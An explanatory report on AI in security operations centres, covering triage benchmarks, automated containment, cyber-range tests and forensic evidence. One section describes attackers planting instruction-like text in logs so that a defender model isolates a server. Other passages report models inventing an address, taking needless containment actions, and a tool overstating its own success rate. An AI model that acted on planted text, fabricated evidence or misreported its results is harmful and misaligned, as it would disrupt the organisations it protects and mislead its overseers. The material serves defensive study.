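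Computers, network devices and programs send telemetry to a central log system called a SIEM (security information and event management). Each detection rule describes one suspicious pattern, such as fifty failed logins in a minute. People write the rules broadly because they prefer false alerts to missed attacks. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (2026) uses a data set in which six rules raised 15,060 alerts in one week.

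*True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, by Yang, Chen and colleagues, analysed 115 million alerts from the network monitor at a University of Illinois supercomputing centre. The monitor raised 24,000 to 134,000 alerts a day between 2018 and 2022. Only 0.01% were related to a successful attack. At least 27% came from failed attacks, and 49% were benign triggers, where the rule matched what it was meant to match but the activity had a legitimate explanation.

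Suppose a rule at the wholesaler flags logins from abroad. If the software places an office computer in Singapore by mistake, the alert is a false positive in the strict sense, and a better rule would prevent it. The alert is instead a benign trigger if the sales director really is in Singapore, and no rule can recognise that without data on the director's travel plans. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed SOC staff for *99% False Positives* and found that most of the alerts staff call false positives are benign triggers. Below, "false alert" means either kind.

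A successful attack can set off many alerts. In November 2021 an attacker got into a database server at the Illinois centre at 3:42 a.m., downloaded files two minutes later, and then used the server to scan other machines and guess passwords. The monitor raised about 1,100 alerts, 1,069 of them of a single type. Other attacks raise no alerts, so sorting alerts faster does not help detect them. Yang and colleagues found that 4 of the 11 successful attacks in those four years could not have been detected from network alerts. The proportions will differ elsewhere, because the centre's network is unusually open and they had only its network alerts.

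### Waiting in the queue, and investigating

Alert triage usually starts with a first-line analyst, who either closes an alert or escalates it to more experienced colleagues. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), two of whom spent 14 months as analysts in a university's SOC, describe the work in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*. If an alert reports contact with a suspicious address, the analyst checks the address with reputation services, searches the logs for the internal address that contacted it, finds out which device had that internal address at the time, and looks up the device's owner. Then the analyst decides and writes a report. Analysts spend much of a shift copying values between browser tabs, and only a small fraction of it making judgements.

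Three analysts at the university estimate that a routine alert takes 8 to 20 minutes to investigate. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives 10 to 20 minutes for a high-severity alert at a large internet company. The average breakout time is 29 minutes, so a single investigation can use up half of the time available.

The wait before the investigation can be much longer. Suppose one analyst covers the night for a firm that monitors the wholesaler's network. Ten alerts arrive every hour and each takes 15 minutes, so the analyst handles four an hour. After eight hours, 48 alerts are waiting. If the analyst takes them in the order they arrived, the newest will wait 12 hours.

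If a model halves the time per alert, saving seven and a half minutes on each, only 16 alerts are waiting after eight hours. The newest will wait two hours, ten hours less than without the model. If the model instead closes most alerts by itself and passes on three an hour, the analyst keeps up and the queue almost disappears. Real teams take the most severe alerts first, which helps only if the severity ratings are right.

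Both delays belong to R, the reaction time in Schwartau's rule. The only time that published studies of AI triage measure is how long the investigation takes, so they leave out what may be the larger gain. They also measure whether the model's decisions are right, which matters more once the model closes alerts that no person will look at again.

### Five ways of running a model on the same alerts

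In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, a test that resembles an analyst's real task. They replayed a public four-day recording of a network under attack through a live log system and sampled 1,247 of the resulting alerts, 225 of which came from the attack. The model got each alert along with a set of search tools, and had to work out what to look for before escalating or dismissing it.

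They ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 in five common ways.

| Approach | What the model does | Attack alerts missed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 40.4% |
| Self-Refine | Investigates, then criticises and revises its own answer | about 51% |
| ReAct | Chooses each search in the light of the last result | about 52% |
| Self-Consistency | Investigates three times and takes the majority verdict | 54.2% |
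| Chain-of-Verification | Investigates, then writes and answers questions to check itself | 70.2% |

The simplest of the five approaches did best, at about a sixth of the cost of the most elaborate one. Of the 225 attack alerts, 199 were caught by at least one approach, so the evidence needed to identify an attack was usually available.

The transcripts show three recurring failures.

**The model treated empty searches as evidence that an alert was false.** When none of its searches returned a record, ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts, compared with 30.3% when at least one search found something. But a search can also come back empty because the query was poorly chosen. In a later test, an attacker was trying one web address after another. The model searched for the address in the alert, which the attacker had tried only once, and found nothing except the alert itself. A search for all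 of the same visitor's activity would probably have revealed the scan. Investigations that found no records account for 211 of the 602 misses, so about two-thirds need another explanation.

**Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected.** Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts on review, correcting 16 errors and introducing 79. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and introduced 132. In 74 of Self-Refine's 95 changes, the model had only reread the same evidence, without retrieving any new records.

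**The model searched about as much before dismissing an alert as before escalating it.** A careful investigator would do more work before dismissing, because an escalated alert gets a second look and a dismissed one may not. All five approaches showed this pattern, and four of them had found fewer records when they dismissed. ReAct averaged 0.92 successful searches before a dismissal and 1.24 before an escalation.

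### A separate challenger and judge

Tsegai and colleagues then designed a system, AIDA, to avoid these failures. A "Strategist" chooses the searches and commits to a verdict, citing the evidence. Ordinary software runs the searches and records an empty result as a gap in the evidence. An "Adversary" sees the verdict and the evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning, and looks for contradictions and missing facts. A "Judge" then decides or orders another round of searches. To dismiss an alert, the Judge needs either positive evidence of a harmless explanation or a sufficiently complete search.

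One alert concerned a successful login to a mail account. The Strategist found seven such logins in three minutes and called it an attack. The Adversary pointed out that there had been no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would look the same. The Judge correctly dismissed the alert.

On the same 1,247 alerts, AIDA missed 7 of the 225 that came from the attack (3.1%). It escalated 230 alerts (18.4%), of which 12 were false. The escalation rate is high only because 18% of the alerts came from the attack. Each alert took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents.

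The Challenger and the Judge probably contribute less than the design suggests. On a subset of 300 alerts, the Strategist working alone caught 50 of 54 attack alerts, exactly as many as the full system, while processing less than a fifth as much text. The other two roles cut its false escalations from five to one. On the full set, the Judge overruled the Strategist 31 times, always to dismiss a false alert, so it never caught an attack that the Strategist had missed. Most of the improvement in catching attacks must therefore come from how the Strategist investigates. Its instructions include a warning that for scans the alert itself may be the only evidence. Tsegai and colleagues tuned the instructions on 170 other alerts from the same recording, which may have favoured AIDA in the comparison.

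The recording is also a narrow test because its attack alerts vary so little. Of the 225, 220 came from two kinds of website scan, an early stage of an attack. AIDA missed four of the other five, including one of the two alerts for an attacker gaining higher rights, the kind a defender would most want to catch. Two rules about web server errors fired 220 times in the sample, every time because of the attack. A filter that escalated every alert from those two rules would have beaten AIDA, catching 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false escalations. Nobody could have known in advance that this filter would work so well, and on an ordinary network broken links set off the same rules.

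AIDA also did well on a second recording with a wider range of attacks, catching 19 of the 20 attack alerts in a set of 337 alerts. Tsegai and colleagues did not run the five simpler approaches on that recording.

All 225 attack alerts belong to a single attack. Even the worst approach escalated 67 of them, and an analyst who opened any of these might have uncovered the rest. The share of missed alerts therefore exaggerates the danger when an attacker sets off many alerts. But an intruder with a stolen password may set off only one, and missing it would mean missing the attack.

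GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. The five approaches would probably miss fewer attacks with a current model, but nobody has published a rerun. Results within AIDA depended heavily on the model. Qwen3.5 9B, a small model that anyone can download, matched GPT-4.1, while the older Llama 3.1 8B caught fewer than one attack alert in ten.

### Amazon's test, and why its result looks so different

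The other large test, from Amazon's cloud business, gives far more favourable results. Begimher, Leo and colleagues (2026) built *SIR-Bench* from 129 patterns in the records of real incidents. They recreated each incident's servers, storage and user accounts in a test account and carried out the attacker's actions from a separate account, so that the cloud's own logs recorded them. A model then generated variations, and engineers threw out about 15% of these as unrealistic. The resulting 794 cases were 475 attacks and 319 false alarms, such as routine administration that resembles an attack.

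Amazon's own investigation agent caught 97.1% of the attacks and rejected 73.4% of the false alarms. By comparison, Begimher and colleagues say experienced analysts catch 85 to 90% of attacks and reject 70 to 80% of false alarms. The human figures are rough because they come from unspecified "SOC operational data" and the analysts did not work on the same cases.

The agent did worst on false alarms about malicious files, rejecting only 47.8%. The cloud's log records what people do to a machine from outside, such as starting it or changing its permissions, but not which programs run on it. The overall figure of 73.4% may be a few points too high, because the published rates for the four types of case average about 69%.

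A right verdict does not mean that the agent understood the attack. It found 41.9% of the facts beyond the alert's contents that the engineers thought an investigator should have found. People show a similar gap. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six cases from their own systems. The analysts judged 83% correctly, but only 39% of their explanations identified the real cause.

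ALERT-BENCH's simple approaches missed 40 to 70% of attack alerts and Amazon's agent missed 3%. There are several likely reasons for the gap.

Amazon tested its own purpose-built agent on an unnamed recent model, while Tsegai and colleagues ran general recipes on a 2025 model. AIDA's 3.1% is almost the same as Amazon's 2.9%, so purpose-built instructions may account for much of the difference.

The attacks left different amounts of evidence. Someone who steals cloud credentials, switches to another account and copies files leaves connected records, so an agent that finds one can follow it to the next. A single request in a website scan leads to little other evidence.

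The systems also make different kinds of errors. Direct-Prompt wrongly escalated one of 1,022 false alerts and missed 91 real ones, while Amazon's agent escalated more than a quarter of the false alarms and missed 14 of 475 attacks. A system that escalates whenever it is in doubt catches more attacks but creates more work. However, Amazon's false alarms were harder to reject because its engineers had designed them to look suspicious, whereas ALERT-BENCH's were mostly routine events such as ordinary mail logins.

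### When attacks are rare

More than half of the cases in Amazon's test were attacks. In a real queue hardly any are, and this changes what the same rates mean for the people who receive the escalated alerts. If attacks cause 10 alerts in 10,000, then

attack alerts caught = 10 × 0.971 ≈ 10

false alerts escalated = 9,990 × (1 − 0.734) ≈ 2,660

An analyst would therefore open about 275 escalated alerts for each real one. The other systems' rates give very different workloads.

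| Rates taken from | Attack alerts caught, of 10 | False alerts escalated | Real alerts among those escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's agent | 9.7 | about 2,660 | 1 in 275 |
| Human analysts, by Begimher and colleagues' estimate | 8.5 to 9 | about 2,000 to 3,000 | 1 in 220 to 350 |
| Direct-Prompt on ALERT-BENCH | 6 | about 10 | 2 in 5 |
| AIDA on ALERT-BENCH | 9.7 | about 120 | 1 in 13 |

Checking all 10,000 alerts at 15 minutes each would take 2,500 hours. Amazon's agent would cut this to about 670 hours and AIDA to about 32. Both catch nearly all the attack alerts, so the difference comes almost entirely from how many false alerts they reject. If only 0.01% of alerts came from attacks, as at the Illinois centre, 10,000 alerts would include one attack alert, and Amazon's agent, at the same error rates, would still pass on about 2,660 false ones.

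None of these rates would carry over exactly to a real queue. Amazon's agent would probably reject more than 73.4% of ordinary alerts, because many are easier than the ones its engineers built. AIDA would probably reject a smaller share than it did in its test, where a handful of routine events made up nearly all the false alerts.

A team can also reduce false alerts before triage starts, with or without a model. Risk-based alerting adds up small suspicions about each user or machine and raises an alert only when the total passes a threshold. According to *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?*, one SOC that adopted it reported that the share of its alerts that were real rose from about 7% to 33%, and another reported 80% fewer alerts. These are the SOCs' own figures, and a drop in alerts helps only if the remaining alerts still include the real attacks.

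### What working SOCs report

Several companies sell AI triage, but Banstola and colleagues found little documentation of how these products work beyond marketing material. Their study is the best independent evidence on how AI affects triage time. They built an assistant on a model that ran inside the university's network, so no sensitive data left it. The assistant could look up information and draft a report but could not change anything, and an analyst decided every case.

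Between April and July 2026, six analysts used the tool on 108 tickets, the records in which analysts work through alerts. The three heaviest users said it saved them time, and Banstola and colleagues put the time saved at 30 to 50%.

| Analyst | Tickets | Own estimate without the assistant | Median time with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2 | 42 | 10 to 20 minutes | 9.9 minutes |
| A3 | 39 | about 15 minutes | 7.6 minutes |
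| A5 | 19 | 8 minutes if routine, 20 to 30 if complex | 20.6 minutes |

The evidence for the first two is reasonable, but the evidence for A5 depends on which tickets A5 chose. The measured times include interruptions, so the real saving could be larger, but the analysts guessed the times without the assistant and picked which tickets to give it. The evidence suggests that such an assistant can save several minutes on a suitable alert.

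The saving depended on how quickly a person could check the result. In the first four weeks the analysts used the assistant on only three tickets, because they did not trust text that the model might have made up, and one of them repeated every lookup by hand. The researchers then made the software attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted. In the last four weeks the analysts used it on nearly half of the SOC's tickets.

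The analysts used at least some of the assistant's text in 91% of their reports but agreed with its verdict in only 67%. The assistant labelled 40 alerts uncertain, and the analysts closed 26 of them as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved a kind of encrypted tunnel that looks suspicious in a company but is ordinary at a university, where students run their own devices. None of the assistant's tools contained this fact. A written note would have helped, but somebody would have had to think to write one.

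In one report the assistant named a web address that appeared neither in the alert nor in any search result. The analyst found this out only by asking where the address came from. People who rely on the tool every day may stop asking such questions. One of the three told the researchers, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a study of staff at several SOCs, identifies such over-reliance as a central concern.

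The closest evidence to field data on missed threats comes from *REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026). Two of the three researchers work for the Chinese internet company Baidu, and they tested their own system on past alerts from a large company's SOC. For each type of alert, a model writes triage instructions and rewrites them until it catches every threat in 100 earlier alerts of that type. If it never does, people continue to handle those alerts. The researchers then tested the finished instructions on 150 later alerts of each type.

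| Type of alert | Threats among 150 | Caught by the plain model | Caught with the tuned instructions | False alerts closed with the tuned instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 97.7% | 100% | about 34% |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | 77.3% | 80.7% | about 76% |
| Stolen password data | 19 | 82.7% | 100% | about 47% |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 100% | 100% | about 98% |

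The last column follows from the published accuracy. For phishing, the system caught every threat but left people to review two-thirds of the false alerts. For suspicious programs, it caught every threat among the earlier alerts but missed about one in five threats among the later ones, so a perfect record on past alerts is weak evidence of how it will do on future ones. The test also defines a threat as an alert that the company's analysts escalated, so it counts the model as right when it repeats their mistakes.

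None of these studies shows how many real attacks an AI triage system misses in daily use, and that number cannot be determined from the system's own reports. At the company where Li and colleagues worked, an earlier AI tool reported a high success rate for its investigations, but a manual audit found that the rate was 64.7%. People now check ten of the new system's investigations a day.

Spot checks like these find common errors but not rare ones. At Amazon's rates, if 10 in every 10,000 alerts came from attacks, only about one closed alert in 25,000 would be a missed attack. Someone who checked ten randomly chosen closed alerts a day would need almost seven years on average to find one. A team that stages attacks on its own network can find out much sooner whether the system misses attacks, because it knows beforehand which alerts the system should escalate.

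## Stopping an intrusion while it is under way

Once an analyst or a model decides an alert is real, somebody has to keep the intruder from getting further. Almost every way of doing this also stops legitimate work, so the defender has to decide within minutes how much disruption the evidence justifies.

### Five ways to stop an intruder

The table lists the main containment actions, from least to most disruptive. The last column shows one reasonable way for the wholesaler to divide authority. A session is the period after a login when a system accepts a user's requests without asking for the password again.

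| Action | Cost if the alarm is false | Undoing it | Who may order it |
|---|---|---|---|
| End a session | One user logs in again | Nothing to undo | Software or any analyst |
| Disable an account | One person can't work | One command | Software or any analyst, but a senior analyst for administrators' accounts |
| Isolate a machine | One person can't work, or everyone who needs that server | One command, but some work may be lost | Software or any analyst for an office computer, the system's owner for a server |
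| Cut a network segment | A department or warehouse stops | Minutes to hours | Head of IT |
| Shut down a service | Staff and customers lose it | Often hours | Management |

Less disruptive actions leave an intruder more routes. If defenders only end the session, an intruder who knows the password can log back in. Disabling the account prevents that, but a malicious program may still be running on the machine. Isolating the machine alone cuts off the program, but the intruder can use the stolen password elsewhere. Microsoft therefore recommends containing the user and the device together.

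Isolating a machine is usually better than switching it off. Robert Enderle, an IT consultant quoted in CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), points out that cutting the power destroys the contents of memory, which investigators may need. An isolated machine keeps running and can stay connected to the security software.

The machine that most needs isolating is often one the business cannot work without. Domain controllers are the servers that check logins on a Windows network. Microsoft's *How cyberattackers exploit domain controllers using ransomware* (2025) reports that attackers breach a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks, and that in more than 35% of cases a domain controller is the main machine spreading the ransomware. If the wholesaler isolates its only domain controller, most of its staff will soon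 be unable to work.

### When there is no time to ask

Schwartau's rule, P > D + R, shows when a person can still approve an action. Suppose the wholesaler's software takes 2 minutes to raise an alert, an analyst takes 12 minutes to judge it, a manager takes 10 minutes to approve isolating the machine, and isolating it takes 1 minute. A model could judge the alert in 1 minute.

| Minutes | Analyst judges, manager approves | Model judges, manager approves | Model judges and acts |
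|---|---|---|---|
| Detection (D) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Judging the alert | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| Approval | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Isolation | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D + R | 25 | 14 | 4 |
| To spare if P = 29 | 4 | 15 | 25 |
| To spare if P = 5 | −20 | −9 | 1 |

If the attacker needs 29 minutes, CrowdStrike's average breakout time, all three arrangements are fast enough. Waiting for this manager's approval takes too long if the attacker needs 25 minutes or less, or 14 minutes or less when a model judges the alert. If the attacker needs 5 minutes, the manager would have less than a minute to answer, too little to look at the evidence, so only automatic action is fast enough.

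The software can isolate the machine at once, and the manager can review the decision afterwards and release the machine if the alarm was false. This works for an office computer, but if the software shuts down the order system by mistake, much of the damage is done before anyone can reverse the shutdown.

### How sure the defender has to be

Defenders seldom know for certain that an attack is under way. Let p be the probability that the alarm is real, C the cost of a needless stop, and L the loss that a stop avoids if the attack is real. Acting saves L with probability p and wastes C with probability 1 − p, so on average it pays if p × L is greater than (1 − p) × C. Rearranging gives the rule:

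act if p > C / (C + L)

Suppose, using invented figures, that an attack would cost the wholesaler €500,000. Isolating an office computer needlessly costs €2,000, so it is worth doing if the probability of a real attack, p, is above 2,000 / 502,000, or 0.4%. Shutting down the order system needlessly costs €200,000, so the threshold is 200,000 / 700,000, or 29%. Nobody can estimate p precisely, but the two thresholds are so far apart that a rough guess is often enough.

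The triage systems in the last section show how much this matters. If attacks caused 1 alert in 1,000, about 1 in 275 of the alerts that Amazon's agent escalated would be real (0.36%), which is slightly too low to justify isolating even an office computer without a further check. For AIDA, the share would be 1 in 13 (8%), which is high enough to justify isolating the computer but not shutting down the order system.

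Delay raises the threshold, because the intruder has already copied or encrypted some of the data and a stop can save less.

| Loss still avoidable | Threshold for isolating the computer | Threshold for shutting down the order system |
|---|---|---|
| €500,000 | 0.4% | 29% |
| €100,000 | 2% | 67% |
| €20,000 | 9% | 91% |

If the probability of an attack is 40%, shutting down the order system is the right choice at the start. If, an hour later, the avoidable loss has fallen to €100,000, a shutdown is right only if the investigation has raised the probability above 67%. Waiting for better evidence is therefore worthwhile only if the evidence improves faster than the threshold for a shutdown rises. Isolating the suspicious computer immediately helps because it may stop the damage from growing while the analyst investigates.

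### What deployed products achieve

Automatic attack disruption, a function of Microsoft's Defender security software, can disable accounts and isolate machines without human approval. Microsoft gives a timed example from QNET, a direct-selling company where a user had opened a malicious file. Defender raised its first serious alerts at 09:23:20, decided to isolate the computer at 09:25:02, and had done so by 09:25:28. Of those 128 seconds, it took 102 to reach the decision and only 12 to carry out the isolation itself. QNET's analysts did not have to do anything in that time.

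In early 2024 attackers tried to encrypt about 2,100 user devices and 1,000 servers at a multinational organisation. Microsoft reports that Defender responded within two minutes of recognising the attack and protected more than 2,000 of the devices. The servers ran another company's security product, and Microsoft presents the case as a reason to buy its own.

A vendor chose both accounts from its successes, so they don't show how often the function fails. They do show that automatic containment can finish within five minutes, although 128 seconds would be too slow for the fastest breakouts.

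Microsoft says Defender isolates a device only above a confidence threshold that keeps precision at 99%, so about one isolation in a hundred is a mistake. By the rule above, a 99% threshold would make sense only if a needless stop did 99 times as much harm as the attack. That is far too cautious for most office computers, but Microsoft does not know what each customer uses a computer for, and customers might switch off a tool that often interrupted them. With this threshold, Defender leaves some suspected attacks alone, and Microsoft does not say how many. At present, automatic isolation covers only workstations, so intruders on servers have to be contained by other means.

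### Model-run defenders against live attackers

Independent tests of these products are scarce, but researchers have tested model-run defenders against model-run attackers on practice networks. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) gave an attacker running on Claude Opus 4.6 an hour to collect "flags", files planted on the machines as proof of a break-in. The defender ran either on the same model or on alias2-mini, a smaller one that an organisation can run on its own computers. They tested a defender protecting a single important machine, a separate defender on each machine, and one central defender with full control of all the machines.

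| Flags taken | No defender | One machine defended | A defender on every machine | One central defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of 6 machines | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Network of 30 machines | 20 of 30 | 18 to 21 of 30 | 0 | 0 |

Both defender models gave nearly identical results. Defending one machine achieved little because the attacker used a similar machine next to it, and still captured 60 to 70% of the flags. The paper's summary leaves out these single-machine cases when it gives the attacker's success against defenders as 0 to 55%.

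The perfect scores came more from prevention than from containment. On the small network, the central defender tightened the settings of all six machines within three minutes, before the attacker got in. On the large one, the defenders' firewall rules made every server unreachable. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues counted only flags, so a defender could earn a perfect score by causing an outage that a real company would not accept.

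The defenders were also tested on two more complex networks, built by a company that runs exercises for armed forces and governments. The defender started 30 minutes before the attacker and had the network plan and the administrators' passwords. Each defended row in the table shows a single run.

| Network | Defender | Machines taken over | Attacker detected after | Attacker contained after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
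| Company | None | 11, in 4 h 11 min | | |
| Company | Opus 4.6 | 6, in 12 h 9 min | about 2 hours | never |
| Company | alias2-mini | 11, in 4 h 45 min | about 20 minutes | never |
| Military | None | 16, in about 48 h | | |
| Military | Opus 4.6 | 0, in 6 h 53 min | 32 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Military | alias2-mini | 0, in 4 h 39 min | never | never |

The best result is 48 minutes on the military network, with 32 minutes to detect the attacker and 16 to block it. That would be too slow against an attacker who needs 29 minutes, but it was fast enough here because the attacker was still scanning and guessing passwords at the edge of the network.

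Comparing with 16 machines also overstates the defenders' success, because the undefended attacker had about 48 hours over several sessions and took only three machines in the first, which lasted just over four hours. The smaller model never noticed the attacker and put its blocking rules on its own computer. The network's strong passwords and limits on login attempts kept the attacker out, and they probably helped Opus 4.6 as well.

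Mayoral-Vilches reports a similar test on two robots. With protection, an AI attacker achieved 14% of its objectives on a humanoid robot instead of 79%, and 8% on a robotic lawn mower instead of 75%. The protection, a product of Mayoral-Vilches's own company, combined a firewall and other conventional defences with an AI agent, so the figures don't show how much the agent contributed.

Barbieri, Ferraz and Pereira Júnior (2026) measured containment more directly in *PocketAgents*. In 18 trials, an automated attacker broke into a small company network, and a model could search the network's records and request a block on a particular connection. In 13 trials the model blocked the attacker 26 to 76 seconds after receiving its instructions, and the attacker got no further than the first machine. In the other five trials the attacker infected seven machines and stole four files.

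GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six of its trials, Claude 3.5 Haiku in five and GPT-4o mini in two. When the two older models failed, it was usually because their final answer did not follow the required format, not because they misjudged the evidence. The times exclude detection. All 18 trials used the same attack and none ran without one, so they did not measure how often the models would block harmless traffic.

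### Needless outages

In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) measured the disruption caused by needless defensive actions. They ran 134 two-hour attacks on a practice network of 37 virtual machines. In many of the runs, simulated staff sent emails and opened files, which caused false alerts. Every 30 seconds the automatic defender could switch off a machine, block its traffic to other parts of the network, or wait. It lost points for the time the attacker controlled a machine and for the time its own actions kept one out of use.

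One automatic defender followed a fixed rule and reacted to every alert that pointed to an attack, and two had learned by trial and error in a simulator. None was a language model. Five people experienced in reading logs did the same job. The table shows the points lost with simulated staff present, which are the points lost to damage from the attack plus those lost to the defender's own stops.

| Defender | Attacker heading for one target | Attacker exploring widely |
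|---|---|---|
| None | 2,883 + 0 = 2,883 | 10,875 + 0 = 10,875 |
| Fixed rule | 1,479 + 8,046 = 9,525 | 2,050 + 10,107 = 12,157 |
| Learned | 1,435 + 11,770 = 13,205 | 1,815 + 12,456 = 14,270 |
| Learned, with false alerts in training | 1,655 + 4,157 = 5,812 | 3,032 + 5,565 = 8,597 |
| People | 2,141 + 815 = 2,956 | 1,806 + 1,069 = 2,875 |

All the automatic defenders reduced the damage from the attack, but most caused more loss through their own stops than they prevented. Against the attacker with one target, doing nothing led to a smaller total loss than using any of them. People's stops caused about a fifth as much loss as those of the best automatic defender. However, only five people took part, and the attack took about two hours, which gave them time to think. They would have much less of an advantage against an attacker who needed five minutes.

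The automatic defenders also had no command for bringing a machine back, so they kept losing points for a mistake until the end of the run. Releasing machines automatically after a set time would limit the loss. Microsoft's isolation is time-limited for the same reason, and staff can end it sooner. But a timed release also frees a real intruder if nobody has looked at the machine by then, so a company without a night shift needs a limit that lasts until morning.

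Language models can be just as quick to act. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) gave four models 40 simulated incidents each, with commands to isolate machines, block web domains and reset accounts. Every incident included a real attack.

| Model | Incidents where it acted | Incidents with a needless action | Needless action, as a share of incidents where it acted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
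| DeepSeek 3.2 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| Gemini 3 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

Barnes concludes that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most restrained, but the last column suggests that it made fewer mistakes mainly because it acted in fewer incidents. When the models did act, they stopped the real threat, with about four needless actions for every ten correct ones. That rate would be acceptable for office computers under the threshold rule. The larger worry is how the models would behave when there is no attack. GPT-5.2 acted in all 40 incidents, so the test gives no evidence that it would ever hold back.

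The models took 46 to 62% of their actions without first looking up trustworthy evidence about the machine or account concerned. Ordinary software could enforce this check by refusing to isolate a machine until the model has retrieved records about it.

### Attackers who set off the defence on purpose

An attacker who understands the defence can use it to cause an outage. Enriquez (2026) demonstrates this on a test network with 18 accounts in *Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption*, a paper published by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. According to CSO Online, Enriquez imitated an intruder working through several accounts until Defender's confidence level was high enough to trigger a response. Defender then disabled all 18 accounts, including the local domain administrator's, and nobody could use the domain.

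Each decision to disable an account could pass the threshold rule by itself, although no manager would have approved all 18 together. The software therefore needs a limit, such as five accounts an hour, beyond which a person has to approve any more. The limit would slow the response to a real attack on many accounts, but the company would still have staff who could log in and deal with it.

Another safeguard is to exclude particular accounts and systems from automatic containment. Microsoft lets customers exclude users, devices and addresses but advises against it, because exclusions can make the protection less effective. Intruders most want the accounts that a company would most like to exclude, such as administrators'. A compromise is to exclude only one emergency administrator account that nobody uses from day to day. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper, but told CSO Online that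 customers should leave the function on and adjust it selectively.

Automatic containment can also confuse the defenders. Enriquez describes an incident in spring 2025 in which a user typed a password into a fake website, and within minutes Defender disabled the account and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts did not know Defender had made these changes, mistook them for a spreading attack and called in the security leadership. This could happen more often in an organisation that adds its own AI defender, because commercial products already make decisions that outsiders cannot inspect (Prinos and Brush, 2026). Analysts should therefore receive a message about each automatic action, with the reason for it and a way to undo it.

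### Text planted for the model to read

A model that investigates an intrusion has to read text that the attacker wrote. If the attacker types a sentence into the user name box of a login page, the system may copy it into the log as part of a failed login. The sentence might claim that the company's file server is infected and that the analyst must isolate it. A person would find such a user name odd, but a model may treat it as an instruction or as evidence.

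Barnes planted such text in the incidents and counted how often a model then acted on a name that appeared only in that text. Crude commands to ignore earlier instructions rarely worked. Text that fitted the situation and was written like an ordinary security message worked in 15 to 25% of cases, depending on the model. The count leaves out text that persuades a model to do nothing, which would often be more useful to an intruder.

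Barbieri and colleagues' system limits the damage by giving the model little authority. The model can only submit a form naming an action and a target, not run commands on the network, and ordinary software rejects the form unless the action is on a short list. They also propose rejecting any target that does not appear in the records the model has retrieved, but so far they have applied this check only after the event. Neither check would stop the planted sentence from getting the file server isolated, because isolating a machine may be on the list and the server really exists. The software should therefore also require evidence that the attacker could not have written, such as the file server's own security records.

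### Attacks on the defender itself

A defender with administrator rights is also worth attacking. In one run by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, the attacker and defender shared a computer, and the attacker found the defender's instructions, which contained the administrators' passwords. The researchers then moved the attacker and defender to separate machines.

On the company network, Opus 4.6 changed all the domain passwords but left the default password on the monitoring system, which had recorded the commands that set the new ones. The attacker logged in to that system, read a domain administrator's new password and took over the domain. A defender should secure the monitoring system before changing anything else, and keep passwords out of the commands it runs.

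Four hours into its run on the same network, the smaller model locked itself out by switching off password logins on its own computer without first setting up another way in. The network had no defender from then on. Software can guard against this by restoring the old settings unless the defender confirms within a few minutes that it can still connect.

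## Reconstructing the attack, removing the intruder and restoring systems

A contained intruder may still have a hidden program on one machine and a working password for another, so investigators have to answer four questions before the wholesaler can return to normal.

### Which records answer which question

| Question | Records that can answer it | How the evidence gets lost |
|---|---|---|
| How did they get in? | Logs of gateways, web servers and login services | The device overwrites them, or the organisation deletes them after a set period |
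| How far did they go? | Windows login records, telemetry from security software, logs of the systems that run virtual machines | The intruder deletes them, or the machine never kept any |
| What did they take? | Records of outgoing connections and of access to mailboxes and file stores | Nobody switched the recording on |
| What remains? | Disks, memory, start-up scripts, lists of accounts, backups | Somebody restarts or rebuilds the machine too early |

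In *APTInvestBench*, a test of AI investigators, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) found that proving an attacker's action took at least two records in 70% of cases. For example, one record may show that process 4312 created a file, and a second may be needed to show that process 4312 was the web server.

Some actions leave a trace in only one place. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes intruders who copied a victim's virtual domain controller to take the password database from the copy's disk. They never switched the copy on, so its security software never ran. In the published log extract, the intruder deleted the copy 28 minutes after requesting it. An investigator without that log would probably find nothing wrong.

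### When the records are gone

The BRICKSTORM intrusions lasted 393 days on average, often longer than the victims kept their logs, so Yoder and colleagues at Google and Mandiant often could not establish how the intruders had got in. With 90 days of logs, an investigator who starts on the day of detection sees less than a quarter of a 393-day intrusion. The missing part includes the beginning, and no model can read logs that have been deleted.

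The network devices the intruders chose keep few records, and many organisations leave these devices out of their inventories and central logs. In several cases the intruders had removed BRICKSTORM before anyone looked, and investigators found it only in old backups.

Wang and colleagues measured how much missing records matter. They rebuilt 56 intrusions from published reports as simulated networks with 16.4 million log records, fewer than 0.07% of which came from the attacks. For ten of the intrusions, they withheld some records and counted how many of the attacker's actions a perfect investigator could still prove.

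| Records available | Actions that can be proved |
|---|---|
| All | 97.3% |
| All from computers, and a random half from the network | 94.7% |
| Only those from computers | 85.3% |
| Only the last 4 to 8 hours, depending on the source | 65.3% |
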